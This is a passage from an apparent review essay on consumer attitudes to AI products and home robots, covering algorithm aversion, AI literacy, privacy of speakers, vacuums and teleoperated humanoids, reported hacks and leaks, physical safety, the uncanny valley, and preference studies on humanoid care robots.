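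People suspect that AI is rigid, applying the same rule to every case and missing what is unusual about theirs, like a thermostat that turns the heating down at nine every night even when a child is up with flu. They also worry about its autonomy, fearing that it will act without them, like a fridge that orders groceries nobody asked for. A third source of resistance is group membership, a preference for humans because they are human. Someone may trust a neighbour's recipe more than the same recipe from a smart speaker, and De Freitas and colleagues note that this resistance persists even when an AI tool looks human.

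These worries need different remedies, and some of these conflict. A thermostat that learns the family's habits is less rigid, but it also makes more decisions on its own and is harder to understand. An explanation may reassure the owner of the vacuum, but it won't help someone who objects to a speaker because it isn't human. De Freitas and colleagues also distinguish causes in the tool from causes in the user. A maker can redesign an app that hides what the vacuum is doing, but has much less influence over an owner who assumes that all machines are impossible to understand.

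The word "AI" on a box could raise any of Ram and Sheth's five barriers before the buyer has seen the product do anything, or it might not mean much to the buyer. Gursoy suggests that many people ask, "Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?" This is the value barrier, and a firm could answer it by saying what the AI does. Gursoy also thinks people feel that AI threatens human identity, which would be much harder to answer on a box.

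### Which tasks people will hand over

Consumers' aversion to algorithms depends on the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) argues that consumers expect algorithms to do badly at subjective tasks, which people approach with intuition or emotion, as opposed to objective tasks, which rest on data and measurement. A single household assistant may find the cheapest hour to run the dishwasher, an objective task, and choose the music for a funeral, a subjective one. Its owner can reasonably trust it with the first and not the second.

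*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a Boston University paper by Castelo and colleagues, reports four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000. In one test, people were more likely to click on an advertisement for dating advice from an algorithm when it presented choosing a partner as a matter of quantifiable data. The service was the same, so whether a task seems objective depends partly on how someone describes it. Making algorithms seem more capable of human feeling also increased their use for subjective tasks. Clicks are better evidence than stated intentions, though clicking on an advertisement is free.

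People also want to keep some tasks for themselves, however well a machine does them. *Man Versus Machine* (Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni, 2018) argues that people who see themselves as cooks, cyclists or anglers want credit for the result, and that automation takes that credit away. The studies tested automation rather than the word "AI," but several of the products were for the kitchen.

In the baking experiment, 403 Americans imagined making a loaf and needing to borrow equipment from a friend. Half first read that they were keen amateur bakers. Some could borrow a bread-maker, which does nearly everything, and others a machine that only kneads the dough. They rated their willingness from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely):

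| Machine | Keen bakers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Bread-maker | 0.12 | 1.52 |
| Dough mixer | 1.08 | 1.25 |

Imagining themselves as bakers lowered participants' interest in the bread-maker by 1.40 points (d ≈ 0.77) but did not reliably change their interest in the mixer. Keen bakers evidently do not object to machines in general. Kneading takes less skill, so a baker can let a machine do it and still take credit for the bread.

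The same machine can seem to replace a person or to help them, depending on how the advertisement describes it. In another experiment, 402 students read about either an ordinary set of cooking equipment or an automatic cooking machine. One advertisement for the machine promised to complete the entire process "at the touch of a button," while another said that the cook kept complete control. The students then answered questions about how important cooking was to them, on a scale from 1 to 7. For each additional point, liking was 0.18 points higher for the ordinary set and 0.33 points lower for the push-button machine. There was no reliable relation for the machine that left the cook in control. Students who cared little about cooking preferred the push-button machine to the ordinary set, so the advertisement that appeals to them is a poor choice for enthusiasts.

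Leung and colleagues tested whether keen users simply thought the machines were worse. In an experiment with fishing rods, people generally expected the automatic rod to catch more fish, yet only 45% of those who had read that fishing was part of who they were chose it, compared with 61% of the others. Among 150 American car owners, those who identified more strongly as drivers were more likely to own a manual car, even after the researchers controlled for skill and beliefs about reliability. This result concerns real purchases, but it is a correlation. Most of the others come from imagined situations, in which someone asked to pretend to be a baker may answer as they think a baker would.

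This source of resistance probably matters little for robot vacuums, because few people see vacuuming as part of who they are, but a good deal for cooking machines. A humanoid that does all the housework would get both reactions from the same family, since a parent who hates laundry and loves cooking would want it to do the laundry but not the cooking.

### Knowledge and enthusiasm

Most people assume that teaching the public about AI would reduce distrust of it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports polls of four groups. In each, about two-thirds or more predicted that people who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 senior executives at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at the customers who know more about AI.

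Seven studies mostly found that people who knew more about AI were less receptive to it. In one study, 1,006 Americans, chosen to match the population, took a 25-question test on AI and then said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or suggesting what to do on a date. Each additional correct answer was associated with a 0.10-point lower preference for AI on a seven-point scale, a correlation of about −0.32. Low scorers on such tests also reported using AI tools more often. Across 27 countries, people viewed AI less favourably where more of the population had AI skills, although the relation weakened when the researchers allowed for income, education and life expectancy.

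Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic and awe. When AI does something that seems to need a human quality, such as a sense of humour, a person who does not know how it works finds it magical, feels awe and wants to use it. Someone who knows that the system matches patterns in data is less impressed. People with lower AI literacy scores described AI as more magical and awe-inspiring. They also thought it less capable and less ethical and were more afraid of it, so their enthusiasm cannot come from a higher opinion of what it can do.

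If this mechanism is right, the pattern should disappear for tasks that need no human quality, and in the last study it reversed for them. The researchers gave 1,006 members of a consumer panel either tasks such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet or tasks such as checking its sources. With each additional correct answer on a 17-question test, preference for AI fell by 0.12 points for tasks like writing the opinion piece and rose by 0.08 points for tasks like checking sources.

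Many household devices do work that people do not consider distinctively human. Sensing temperature, which is most of what a thermostat does, is one of the researchers' own examples. If the explanation is right, people who understand AI should be keener on a clever thermostat and less keen on a companion robot that seems to care about them. This is a prediction, since nobody in these studies was choosing a thermostat. The link between understanding AI and attitudes towards it was also weakest when the questions were closest to being about products in general. When 1,000 people rated statements such as whether AI products make their lives easier, the correlation with their test scores was only about −0.07.

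The results cast some doubt on the claim that education cures distrust, but they do not refute it. Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything, so the study does not show what a course on AI would do. People who knew more were less afraid of AI and thought better of its abilities, but they still wanted it less. A course might therefore make people calmer about AI without making them more likely to buy it. By contrast, Europeans with more general schooling were slightly more favourable to robots in the Eurobarometer surveys.

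The finding gives firms an incentive to present AI as magical. Such marketing would appeal most to the people least able to judge the product, and *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (American Marketing Association, 2025) warns that it may lead them to overestimate what AI can do. Tully and colleagues ask firms not to exploit these customers.

### What manufacturers say

Manufacturers have spoken most clearly about personal computers sold as "AI PCs" because they contain a neural processing unit, a chip designed for AI calculations. By December 2024, Dell executives had acknowledged that customers were moving to these machines more slowly than the executives had expected (Fortune, 2024). Michael Dell, the company's founder, was unconcerned and said that such upgrades sometimes go faster and sometimes slower.

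A year later Dell changed its message. At a press briefing for the CES fair in January 2026, its head of product, Kevin Terwilliger, said consumers are "not buying based on AI" and that AI "probably confuses them more than it helps them." PC Gamer's *Dell's CES 2026 chat was the most pleasingly un-AI briefing I've had* also quotes Dell's vice chairman, Jeff Clarke, on the "un-met promise of AI" as a source of demand. heise online's *Dell*, from a German technology site whose staff attended, confirms Terwilliger's remarks.

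Dell was unusually blunt, but other manufacturers also told heise online that powerful NPUs did little for demand. Qualcomm, which makes laptop processors, reportedly found in 2024 that buyers were interested mainly in long battery life, although its machines were the first to support Microsoft's Copilot AI functions. It then emphasised battery life when it introduced the next generation.

These remarks fit Cicek's advice to promote the benefit and leave out the buzzword. But Terwilliger described customers who were confused or indifferent, while Cicek and colleagues found customers who felt less trust. A plainly useful feature might win over an indifferent buyer but not a distrustful one. It is impossible to tell from laptop sales whether buyers are indifferent or distrustful, because price and the timing of upgrades also affect sales. Laptops also raise fewer safety worries than a machine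 that moves around the house.

Dell changed its marketing more than its products. Every product it announced at the briefing still contained an AI processor (NPU), so its advertisements will be less help to customers who want to avoid AI hardware.

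## Privacy: cameras, microphones and remote operators in the home

Privacy worries are usually about something specific, such as who might hear a recording of a family argument, whereas people can dislike the word "AI" without knowing anything about a product. The YouGov and Pew surveys found that privacy worries are common. Whether they are justified depends on what a device records and where its maker sends the recordings.

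### Where the recordings go

An Amazon smart speaker keeps its microphones on so that software inside it can detect a wake word, such as "Alexa." Until then it holds only a few seconds of sound, which it constantly overwrites. After the wake word it streams the request to Amazon's servers, which turn it into text and send back a reply. Ordinary conversation should therefore stay in the house, but the software sometimes activates the speaker by mistake. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played television dialogue to several smart speakers and counted about one false activation an hour.

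Amazon stores Alexa voice recordings until the owner deletes them or chooses automatic deletion. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to samples of the recordings and correct the software's transcripts. Amazon then let owners opt out of human review. In March 2025 it removed an option on a few models to process voice requests locally instead of sending the recordings to its servers.

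A robot vacuum with a camera photographs the floor ahead so that it can tell a sock from a power cable. It usually processes these images itself, but it sends its map of the home to the maker's servers so that the owner's phone can display it. Models that offer live video send that to the servers too. Some makers also collect training images from owners who join a "product improvement" programme. People have to label the objects in those images, and the maker often hires another company whose workers do this. Owners who join the programme may not know that these workers exist.

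The third case is NEO, a humanoid 5 feet 6 inches tall that 1X sells for $20,000 or rents for $499 a month. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot has two cameras, four microphones and a memory that stores information about its users. It connects by wifi, Bluetooth and 5G, so switching off the router would not necessarily take it offline.

NEO also depends on teleoperation, in which a person elsewhere sees through its cameras and moves its body. 1X calls this Expert Mode and presents it as scheduled help with complex tasks that NEO has not learned. But when a Wall Street Journal reporter tested NEO in October 2025, a person in a virtual reality headset controlled everything it did, according to Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of ‘Robotics Slop’*. In July 2026 Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the first robots to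 reach American homes late in the year and to need operators at first. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described an operator in a headset that October. The Chinese company Unitree has told its customers that its robots will also need teleoperation for most tasks, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

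The operators are 1X employees in the United States. Owners can decide when an operator takes over, blur people and mark rooms as off limits, according to The Jerusalem Post. 1X also promises that owners can always see when an operator is active. Notebookcheck reports that 1X sends video and sound from the home to its servers for training, with faces pixelated. This gives limited protection, because family photographs, post and medicine bottles can still identify the occupants quite well.

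It is much harder to find out how long 1X keeps the recordings. People who pay the $200 deposit consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers the website, accounts and payments but not the robot's cameras, microphones or operators. It sets no fixed period for keeping data and instead lists criteria such as how long the data stay relevant. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the full terms of sale appear only at the time of purchase. The deposit is refundable until 14 days after 1X invites the customer to buy, so customers can still read the terms before deciding whether to back out. Both documents are the October 2025 versions, and 1X may have since published terms for the robot itself.

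1X's public statements also differ on whether owners must share their data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes the company's FAQ, in which 1X promises not to sell the data or build profiles from it, and tells owners who do not want to help improve NEO that "you can always opt out." But its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that anyone who buys NEO does so because "you're OK with that social contract," since 1X cannot improve the robot without the data. An owner could opt out of training and still use remote operators, but one who also refused operators would have had a robot that did very little, judging by the 2025 test.

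Tau Robotics, which sends teleoperated humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco, has been more open about its terms. It offered the service to 1,000 households at $30 an hour, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). On each visit it records video, room dimensions and every movement command the operator sends, as PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports. It keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. The Gadgeteer (2026) adds that Tau takes a perpetual licence to the footage, which continues after the customer closes the account, and does not blur faces. But Tau promises not to use facial recognition or sell the data, and it shows the live feed only at an operator station in its own building.

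Customers can put rooms off limits, and Tau's operators receive these instructions before the visit, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. But deletion is limited because Tau cannot "un-train" a model that has already learned from a visit. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer consulted by TechRadar, makes the same point about NEO and adds that police could obtain stored recordings with a warrant. With all these devices, owners have some control over what a camera or microphone picks up, less over who sees the recording, and almost none once it has been used to train a model.

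### Contextual integrity

People who let a cleaner see their bedroom may be horrified to find a photograph of it online. The philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum explains why in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argues that privacy means information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about a rash expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

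Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five elements, and a change in just one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation:

| Element | What the owner of a NEO might expect | A change that might break the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: whom the information is about | The owner | A visiting friend |
| Sender | The robot, in a session the owner scheduled | The robot, under a hacker's control |
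| Recipient | The operator who is folding the laundry | A company that labels images |
| Type of information | Where the clothes are | A bank statement on the table |
| Condition on which it moves | For this task only | Kept to train later models |

Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*. They asked 1,731 American adults how acceptable they found 3,840 information flows, such as a sleep monitor sending its owner's sleeping hours to the manufacturer. Respondents found flows more acceptable with consent, and much less acceptable when the data was used for advertising or stored indefinitely. By that standard, Tau's storage terms are a problem even for customers who like the cleaning.

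The theory is less helpful where people have not yet settled on norms, and few have had a stranger operate a robot in their home. People borrow norms from whatever seems similar. Børnich called NEO safer than hiring a house cleaner, and Gizmodo replied that customers can vet a cleaner, who in any case does not wear a camera and store every detail of the home. Børnich may be right about theft, but a cleaner is less of a privacy risk because what a cleaner sees is not sent to a server. Nissenbaum treats a practice that breaks existing norms as suspect but allows that it may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A teleoperated robot may be justified in this way if it lets a disabled person live alone, but the case is weaker for someone who just dislikes folding shirts.

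### What people ask for

The most detailed evidence on robots comes from interviews. For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans in March and April 2024 about social robots, which interact with people by following social rules. All 19 had owned a smart home device and used a chatbot. The interviewers described a robot that combined the features of five products on sale at Amazon, including Astro. It could recognise faces and voices, map the home and adapt to its users. To make the robot seem real, the interviewers said they were helping a company collect feedback, then told participants the truth afterwards. They did not mention privacy until the last part of the interview.

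Almost everyone raised a privacy or security concern before that point. About half worried about sound and video, and only a few about the robot's ability to move around. One imagined it digging through a purse to look at credit cards. Nobody mentioned that an AI model can memorise personal details in training and reveal them to other users. Participants seem to have thought of the robot as a smart speaker with wheels, and so worried about what they already knew from smart speakers.

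Their concerns also changed with the use that the interviewers described:

| Imagined use | Most common worry |
|---|---|
| For oneself | Little or none |
| For a child | The child's data and social development |
| For an older relative | Too difficult to use |
| For a shared household | Other members seeing one's data |
| Education | False information |
| Medical help | Unreliable decisions |
| Therapy | Less effective than a human therapist |

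People asked for fairly simple controls. Some wanted a light or sound to show when the robot was recording, and a few wanted to review and delete its data or cover its sensors. One asked for "a kill switch." Parents wanted the robot to ask permission before using a child's image. Most wanted the maker to explain its practices on the box or online. NEO and Tau's cleaners already have some of these controls, such as letting owners put rooms off limits, but deleting footage from Tau does not remove its influence on a model that has already used it.

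A sample of 19 people is too small to show how common these views are, and Bell and colleagues use phrases such as "about half" instead of giving counts. Most participants were between 35 and 54 and well educated. The researchers recruited only people who had owned a smart device, so they did not hear from those who refuse to have one.

### Leaks and hijackings

In December 2022 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that intimate pictures taken by Roomba vacuums in 2020 had appeared in private groups on Facebook and other sites. One showed a woman on the toilet and another a child on a hallway floor. The vacuums' maker, iRobot, had sent the images to a data company, Scale AI, whose contract workers in Venezuela labelled them and shared some with one another. The robots were development versions given to employees and paid testers, who iRobot said had signed agreements to send it video.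 The following month, some of them told Guo that they felt misled because they had not understood that people would look at the pictures. In Nissenbaum's terms, the pictures had gone to a different recipient from the one they had agreed to.

iRobot said it would end its relationship with the company responsible for the leak. Its revenue fell by about a quarter in 2022 and again in 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. But most of the first fall came before Guo's story, and cheaper rivals from China were taking its customers throughout. Its accounts cannot show whether the pictures cost it any sales.

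In May 2024 hackers took over customers' Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities. One shouted racist abuse at a Minnesota lawyer's family, and another chased a dog in Los Angeles. The Australian broadcaster ABC uncovered the attacks that October and showed that an intruder could bypass the camera's PIN because only the phone app checked it. Security researchers had demonstrated that flaw in December 2023. Ecovacs said the hackers had used passwords obtained elsewhere. It blocked the internet address behind the attack and promised a security update for November. Its worldwide revenue grew by about 7% in 2024, but Chinese subsidies for home appliances helped, so the total is weak evidence of whether its vacuums became less popular with Americans.

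In the largest known case of 2026, reported by The Verge in February, Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller when he found that DJI's servers also gave him access to roughly 7,000 other people's vacuums in 24 countries. He could get live video, sound and floor plans. DJI does not publish sales of the Romo. It fixed the flaw with updates that month. Romo owners could not have prevented the access themselves, whereas stronger passwords might have protected the owners in the Ecovacs attack if Ecovacs's explanation is right.

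A dispute over Amazon's Ring cameras in 2026 began with an advertisement rather than a leak. During the Super Bowl on 8 February, Ring promoted Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for a lost dog in footage from outdoor cameras in the neighbourhood. The camera's owner decides whether to share a match, but Ring had switched the feature on by default, and critics objected that the network could also be used to find people. In 2023 Ring had paid $5.8 million to settle a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, which said that an employee had watched thousands of videos from women's bedrooms and bathrooms.

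Four days after the advertisement, Ring and Flock Safety, a company that makes licence-plate cameras for police, cancelled a planned link between their systems. Ring said the work would have taken more time and resources than it had expected. It kept Search Party, which owners can switch off. Amazon does not report Ring's sales separately, so no public figure shows how many customers left.

No comparable incident involving a teleoperated humanoid is on record, but very few homes have had one of these robots. The OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, listed the launch as a privacy risk with no harm reported. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November 2026.

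### People who did not choose the device

A device's buyer can read the terms, but a guest usually can't and may not know the device is there. Only a few of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed thought of this, including a man who expected the robot to make his roommate uncomfortable. Another participant mentioned house guests as people who might get into the robot's data, not as people the robot would record. This is understandable in someone considering a purchase, but it suggests that buyers will not reliably protect their visitors' interests.

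Most participants had at least one privacy or security concern about a child using the robot, but hardly any had one about using it themselves. One mother worried that the camera would catch her daughter getting changed. American law protects data that companies collect from children under 13 but not data about them, as Bell and colleagues point out, so it may not cover a robot that films a child while talking to the parents. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over a complaint that it had indefinitely kept children's Alexa recordings, which the law does cover.

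Domestic workers are in a weaker position than guests because they cannot easily leave. In interviews for *Bystanders' Privacy* (Bernd, Abu-Salma and Frik, 2020), many nannies accepted that parents might want cameras, but they wanted to know about them and found it hard to object to an employer. Remote operators are also workers whose employer records them. Tau's log of movement commands is a complete record of how its operators do their job.

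*Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019), a study of homes where several people shared smart devices, found that the person who sets up the devices tends to end up in control of them. Others in the family may not have the app, so they may be unable to see what it stores. This is dangerous in a home with an abusive partner, and the option of watching through NEO's cameras from anywhere, which 1X advertises as a convenience, would make it worse.

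### The privacy paradox

Many people say they care about privacy but then buy devices that record them, as the uneasy smart speaker owners in Edison Research's survey did. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. These owners may not really mind being recorded, may see no way to avoid it, or may think the speaker is worth the loss of privacy.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) provides the strongest evidence of indifference to privacy. The researchers asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' e-mail addresses and offered some of them a pizza in return. This small incentive made students more willing to hand over the addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy. The experiment measured real behaviour, but because the addresses belonged to friends, it may be better evidence of how people treat bystanders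 than of how they value their own data.

The case for resignation rests on *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), in which Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 Americans. They classed 58% as resigned, meaning that these people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. Only a small minority thought a discount was a fair exchange for data that a company collected without their knowledge. People who knew more about how marketers use data were more likely to be resigned, which makes it harder to argue that they had weighed the exchange and were content. One of Bell's participants used the same words as Børnich, calling data collection "part of the social contract that we have with all these companies." Børnich meant that buyers agree to the deal, but the participant found what the companies know "so terrifying."

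Barbosa, Zhang and Wang (2020), cited by Bell and colleagues, found that the immediate benefits of smart home devices outweigh privacy concerns for many consumers. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011) tested whether buyers would pay for privacy by having people buy batteries and a sex toy online with their own money. When the search results showed how well each shop protected privacy, people tended to choose the better shops and paid about 60 cents more for goods that cost about $15. So at least some of the indifference to privacy in ordinary shopping is ignorance, since most boxes and websites carry no such rating.

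For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 users and 17 non-users of smart speakers. Some non-users distrusted the manufacturers, and others saw no use for a speaker. Users tended to trust the companies or to assume that the companies already had their data, and few used the privacy controls. Studies that include only owners miss the people whose concerns kept them from buying a speaker.

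The paradox is therefore weaker than it looks, and a purchase alone is weak evidence of the buyer's motive. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a NEO learning from data collected in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 47% were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, 39% called it awful and a breach of privacy, and 6% were happy to let it train. The sample is self-selected and respondents were not committing to spend $20,000, but many of the undecided would presumably buy a good enough robot while remaining just as unsure about the data.

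Tau comes close to making the trade between privacy and price explicit, because it tells customers that recording is the reason for its price. But it has not offered a more expensive cleaning in which the footage isn't stored, so its customers have had no chance to show how much they would pay for privacy. Its prices have since risen to $60 a week for two robots or $100 for a single visit. If Tau sold both versions, the share of customers who paid extra would measure the value of privacy in the home better than any of the surveys, at least for the person who books the cleaning.

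## Robot bodies, physical safety and personal care

A home robot can injure people as well as record them. Most domestic robots are too small to do much harm. A robot vacuum weighs a few kilograms, stays on the floor and stops when its battery runs out. But a humanoid is as tall as an adult, carries much of its weight well above the floor and works within reach of children and pets.

The danger of a fall depends on the robot's height and weight. If a robot's weight is spread evenly along its height L and it topples without bending, its head hits the floor at a speed of √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The fall releases energy of mgL/2, where m is the robot's mass. For a robot 186 cm tall that weighs 80 kg, that is about 27 km/h and 730 joules, the same energy as a bowling ball dropped from roughly ten metres. 1X's NEO, at 168 cm and about 30 kg, would fall almost as fast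 but with a third of the energy. Real robots bend and may catch themselves, so these figures describe a bad fall rather than a typical one.

Switching off a two-legged robot does not make it safe, because it has to keep balancing and may collapse, whereas a wheeled robot stands still when its motors stop. A guest on the radio programme Science Friday expected that a single accident, such as a robot falling on a pet, would turn people against having humanoids at home. Homes are also harder to walk in than warehouses. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* lists slippery stairs and people rushing past among the things that humanoids handle badly.

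Robots with arms can trap a finger in their joints or grippers. A maker can limit the arms' force, but a robot that helps someone out of bed has to be strong enough to injure them. Hacking is also more serious. Makers need remote access to repair a robot, and James Vincent's article *Kicking Robots*, written for Harper's Magazine and excerpted by Longreads (2025), notes that this could give an attacker physical access to the house. Hackers used the vacuum in Los Angeles to chase a dog, but they might be able to make a humanoid unlock the front door.

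### The uncanny valley

People can also find a humanlike machine unsettling even when it is safe. The best-known account of this feeling is a 1970 essay by Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor in Tokyo, available in an authorised English translation as *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012). Mori proposed that people's affinity for a machine grows as it becomes more humanlike, drops sharply when it is almost human, and recovers as it becomes indistinguishable from a person. He called the drop the uncanny valley.

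An industrial robot arm is at the start of Mori's curve, and a toy robot is halfway up the first hill. A realistic artificial hand is near the bottom of the valley, because someone who shakes it expects warm flesh and feels a cold, limp grip. Movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. Mori's example was a robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, whose smile became creepy when slowed to half speed. To avoid the valley, Mori advised designers to aim for the first hill, with a moderate likeness or a deliberately nonhuman design.

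The essay rested on observation and conjecture, and later researchers have disagreed about how to test it. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025) write in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* that a strict test needs at least five steps from artificial to human, separate ratings of how human each step looks, a direct measure of eeriness, and a dip somewhere in the more humanlike half. Many studies fall short.

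*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) combined 247 effects from 72 studies and found a large average effect (g = 1.01, where g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples). Small studies with large effects seemed to be over-represented, probably because journals prefer striking results. Without the least precise quarter of the effects, the average fell to 0.68, which is still considerable.

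That average combines two comparisons. Almost-human figures scored much worse than real humans (1.34), but the gap between them and more mechanical figures was about half as large (0.64). The smaller gap is the relevant one for a robot maker, since nobody is choosing between a robot and a perfect copy of a person. Many of the experiments used distorted faces or images that blend a robot with a person, and distorted faces produced the largest effects.

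The evidence is weaker for robots that exist. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, left out blended images and virtual characters and pooled 131 ratings of real robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. Where H is how human a robot seemed, from 1 to 5, their best-fitting curve was

Likeability = 8.94 − 6.19H + 2.28H² − 0.25H³

Over most of the range, more humanlike robots were more likeable. Likeability stopped rising at a humanlikeness score of about 4, which could be the edge of the uncanny valley or just a plateau. Hardly any of the robots scored above 3.5, so Mara and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject the drop in likeability that Mori predicted. They found that moving robots seemed more human than still ones but were no more or less likeable, contrary to Mori's idea that movement exaggerates people's reactions, though only 19 of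 the ratings were of still robots.

More recent work suggests that the dip depends on how closely people look. Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, showed people images that blended robots with humans. Blurring the images reduced the fall in familiarity at intermediate human likeness. Mori had made a similar observation about Japanese bunraku puppets, which audiences find appealing from their seats although the puppets are not very realistic up close. Owners of household robots, unlike these audiences, see them at close range every day.

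A robot's behaviour may matter more than its looks. In an online survey of 218 students, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2026, *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism*) found that more humanlike facial expressions raised affinity for a domestic robot, but a more humanlike appearance alone did not.

NEO, Tesla's Optimus and similar robots have no realistic skin and often no face. They belong somewhere on the first hill of Mori's uncanny valley graph, before the valley, so the theory gives little reason to expect revulsion. Some people still find them creepy, and they cite the robots' cameras and size as much as their near-human looks.

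### One humanoid or several machines

The most direct evidence on household humanoids comes from *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (2025). Radka, Layne and Cakmak recruited 76 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and asked them to compare a humanoid with a special-purpose robot for eight household and care tasks.

The researchers made the pictures with AI image generators. The same humanoid appeared in every scene, helping an older person, while the special-purpose robot changed with the task. Some special-purpose robots resembled existing products, such as a Roomba, a stairlift and a feeding aid, and others were robot arms of a kind still in research. Participants could assume that every robot had been through extensive testing and had approval from the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices.

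In the first study, 40 people chose which robot they would prefer at home for each task:

| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Medication | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
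| One humanoid or several special-purpose robots | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

Overall, 45% preferred several special-purpose robots and 37.5% preferred one humanoid. In the second study, 36 other people rated all 16 combinations of robot and task and then ranked the robots. Of these, 58% ranked special-purpose robots first and about 36% ranked the humanoid first. The humanoid led for dressing, cooking and laundry in both studies, but for eating only in the first.

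The overall preference is less certain than these percentages suggest. Across the studies combined, 39 people preferred special-purpose robots and 28 preferred a humanoid. If the public were evenly divided, about one sample in five would show a gap at least that large. The evidence of a preference is stronger for some tasks. The 28 to 10 split on stairs would hardly ever arise by chance, and in the second study people rated the special-purpose robot significantly higher for medication, getting around, stairs and vacuuming. Ratings did not differ significantly for the other four tasks, including the three where the humanoid led.

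Radka and colleagues note that people could recognise the special-purpose robots in those four wins as real products. Participants compared a stairlift with a humanoid carrying someone upstairs, which no company has tried to sell, and one wrote, "I would absolutely not in a million years want this." When participants preferred the humanoid, the alternative was usually an unfamiliar robot arm. The cooking arm held a sharp utensil, which one participant found "a little scary." The results may therefore reflect how familiar the machines were more than whether they had a human shape.

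People who preferred special-purpose robots thought them cheaper, more reliable and less intrusive, and several considered a humanoid too bulky for simple jobs. They imagined it tripping, glitching or running out of battery while holding a person, despite assurances about testing. Others worried about privacy. One disliked the "eerie black blank face" and another compared it to a security camera, although the picture showed no camera in use.

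Participants had mixed views on how care from a robot would affect dignity. They tended to agree that a humanoid feeding them would reduce their sense of agency, and one thought being carried by a robot would be humiliating. Another thought a feeding robot would give people more dignity, because they would no longer depend on someone else at every meal.

Many participants would still accept a humanoid. In the second study, about 19% called it unacceptable overall, compared with 11% for special-purpose robots. The share rejecting the humanoid ranged from 17% to 56% depending on the task. When participants saw marketing pictures of the humanoids NEO, Optimus and Figure 02 working in homes, they agreed on average that the robots would be useful, safe and comfortable to have around. The promise of FDA approval probably raised the safety ratings for the invented robots, since several people gave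 it as a reason for their ratings.

Radka and colleagues also describe a panel at HRI 2025, a conference on human-robot interaction, of six people with disabilities who already used robots for help at home. The researchers asked whether they would like a humanoid to help with everyday tasks, and all six said no. One called the idea creepy. Another compared it to making self-driving cars by putting humanoids in the driver's seat. PC Gamer's *'It has to be 100 percent safe because I cannot escape it'* takes its title from a third panellist. Few of the online participants would have faced that danger, since most could leave the room if a robot malfunctioned.

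Six people are far too few to represent disabled people in general, and they answered in front of one another. But they knew what it is like to depend on a machine, while the online participants, whose average age was about 39, judged pictures and had to imagine needing help. Radka and colleagues acknowledge that a picture cannot convey how it feels to share a room with a moving, six-foot metal object.

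### People who need help

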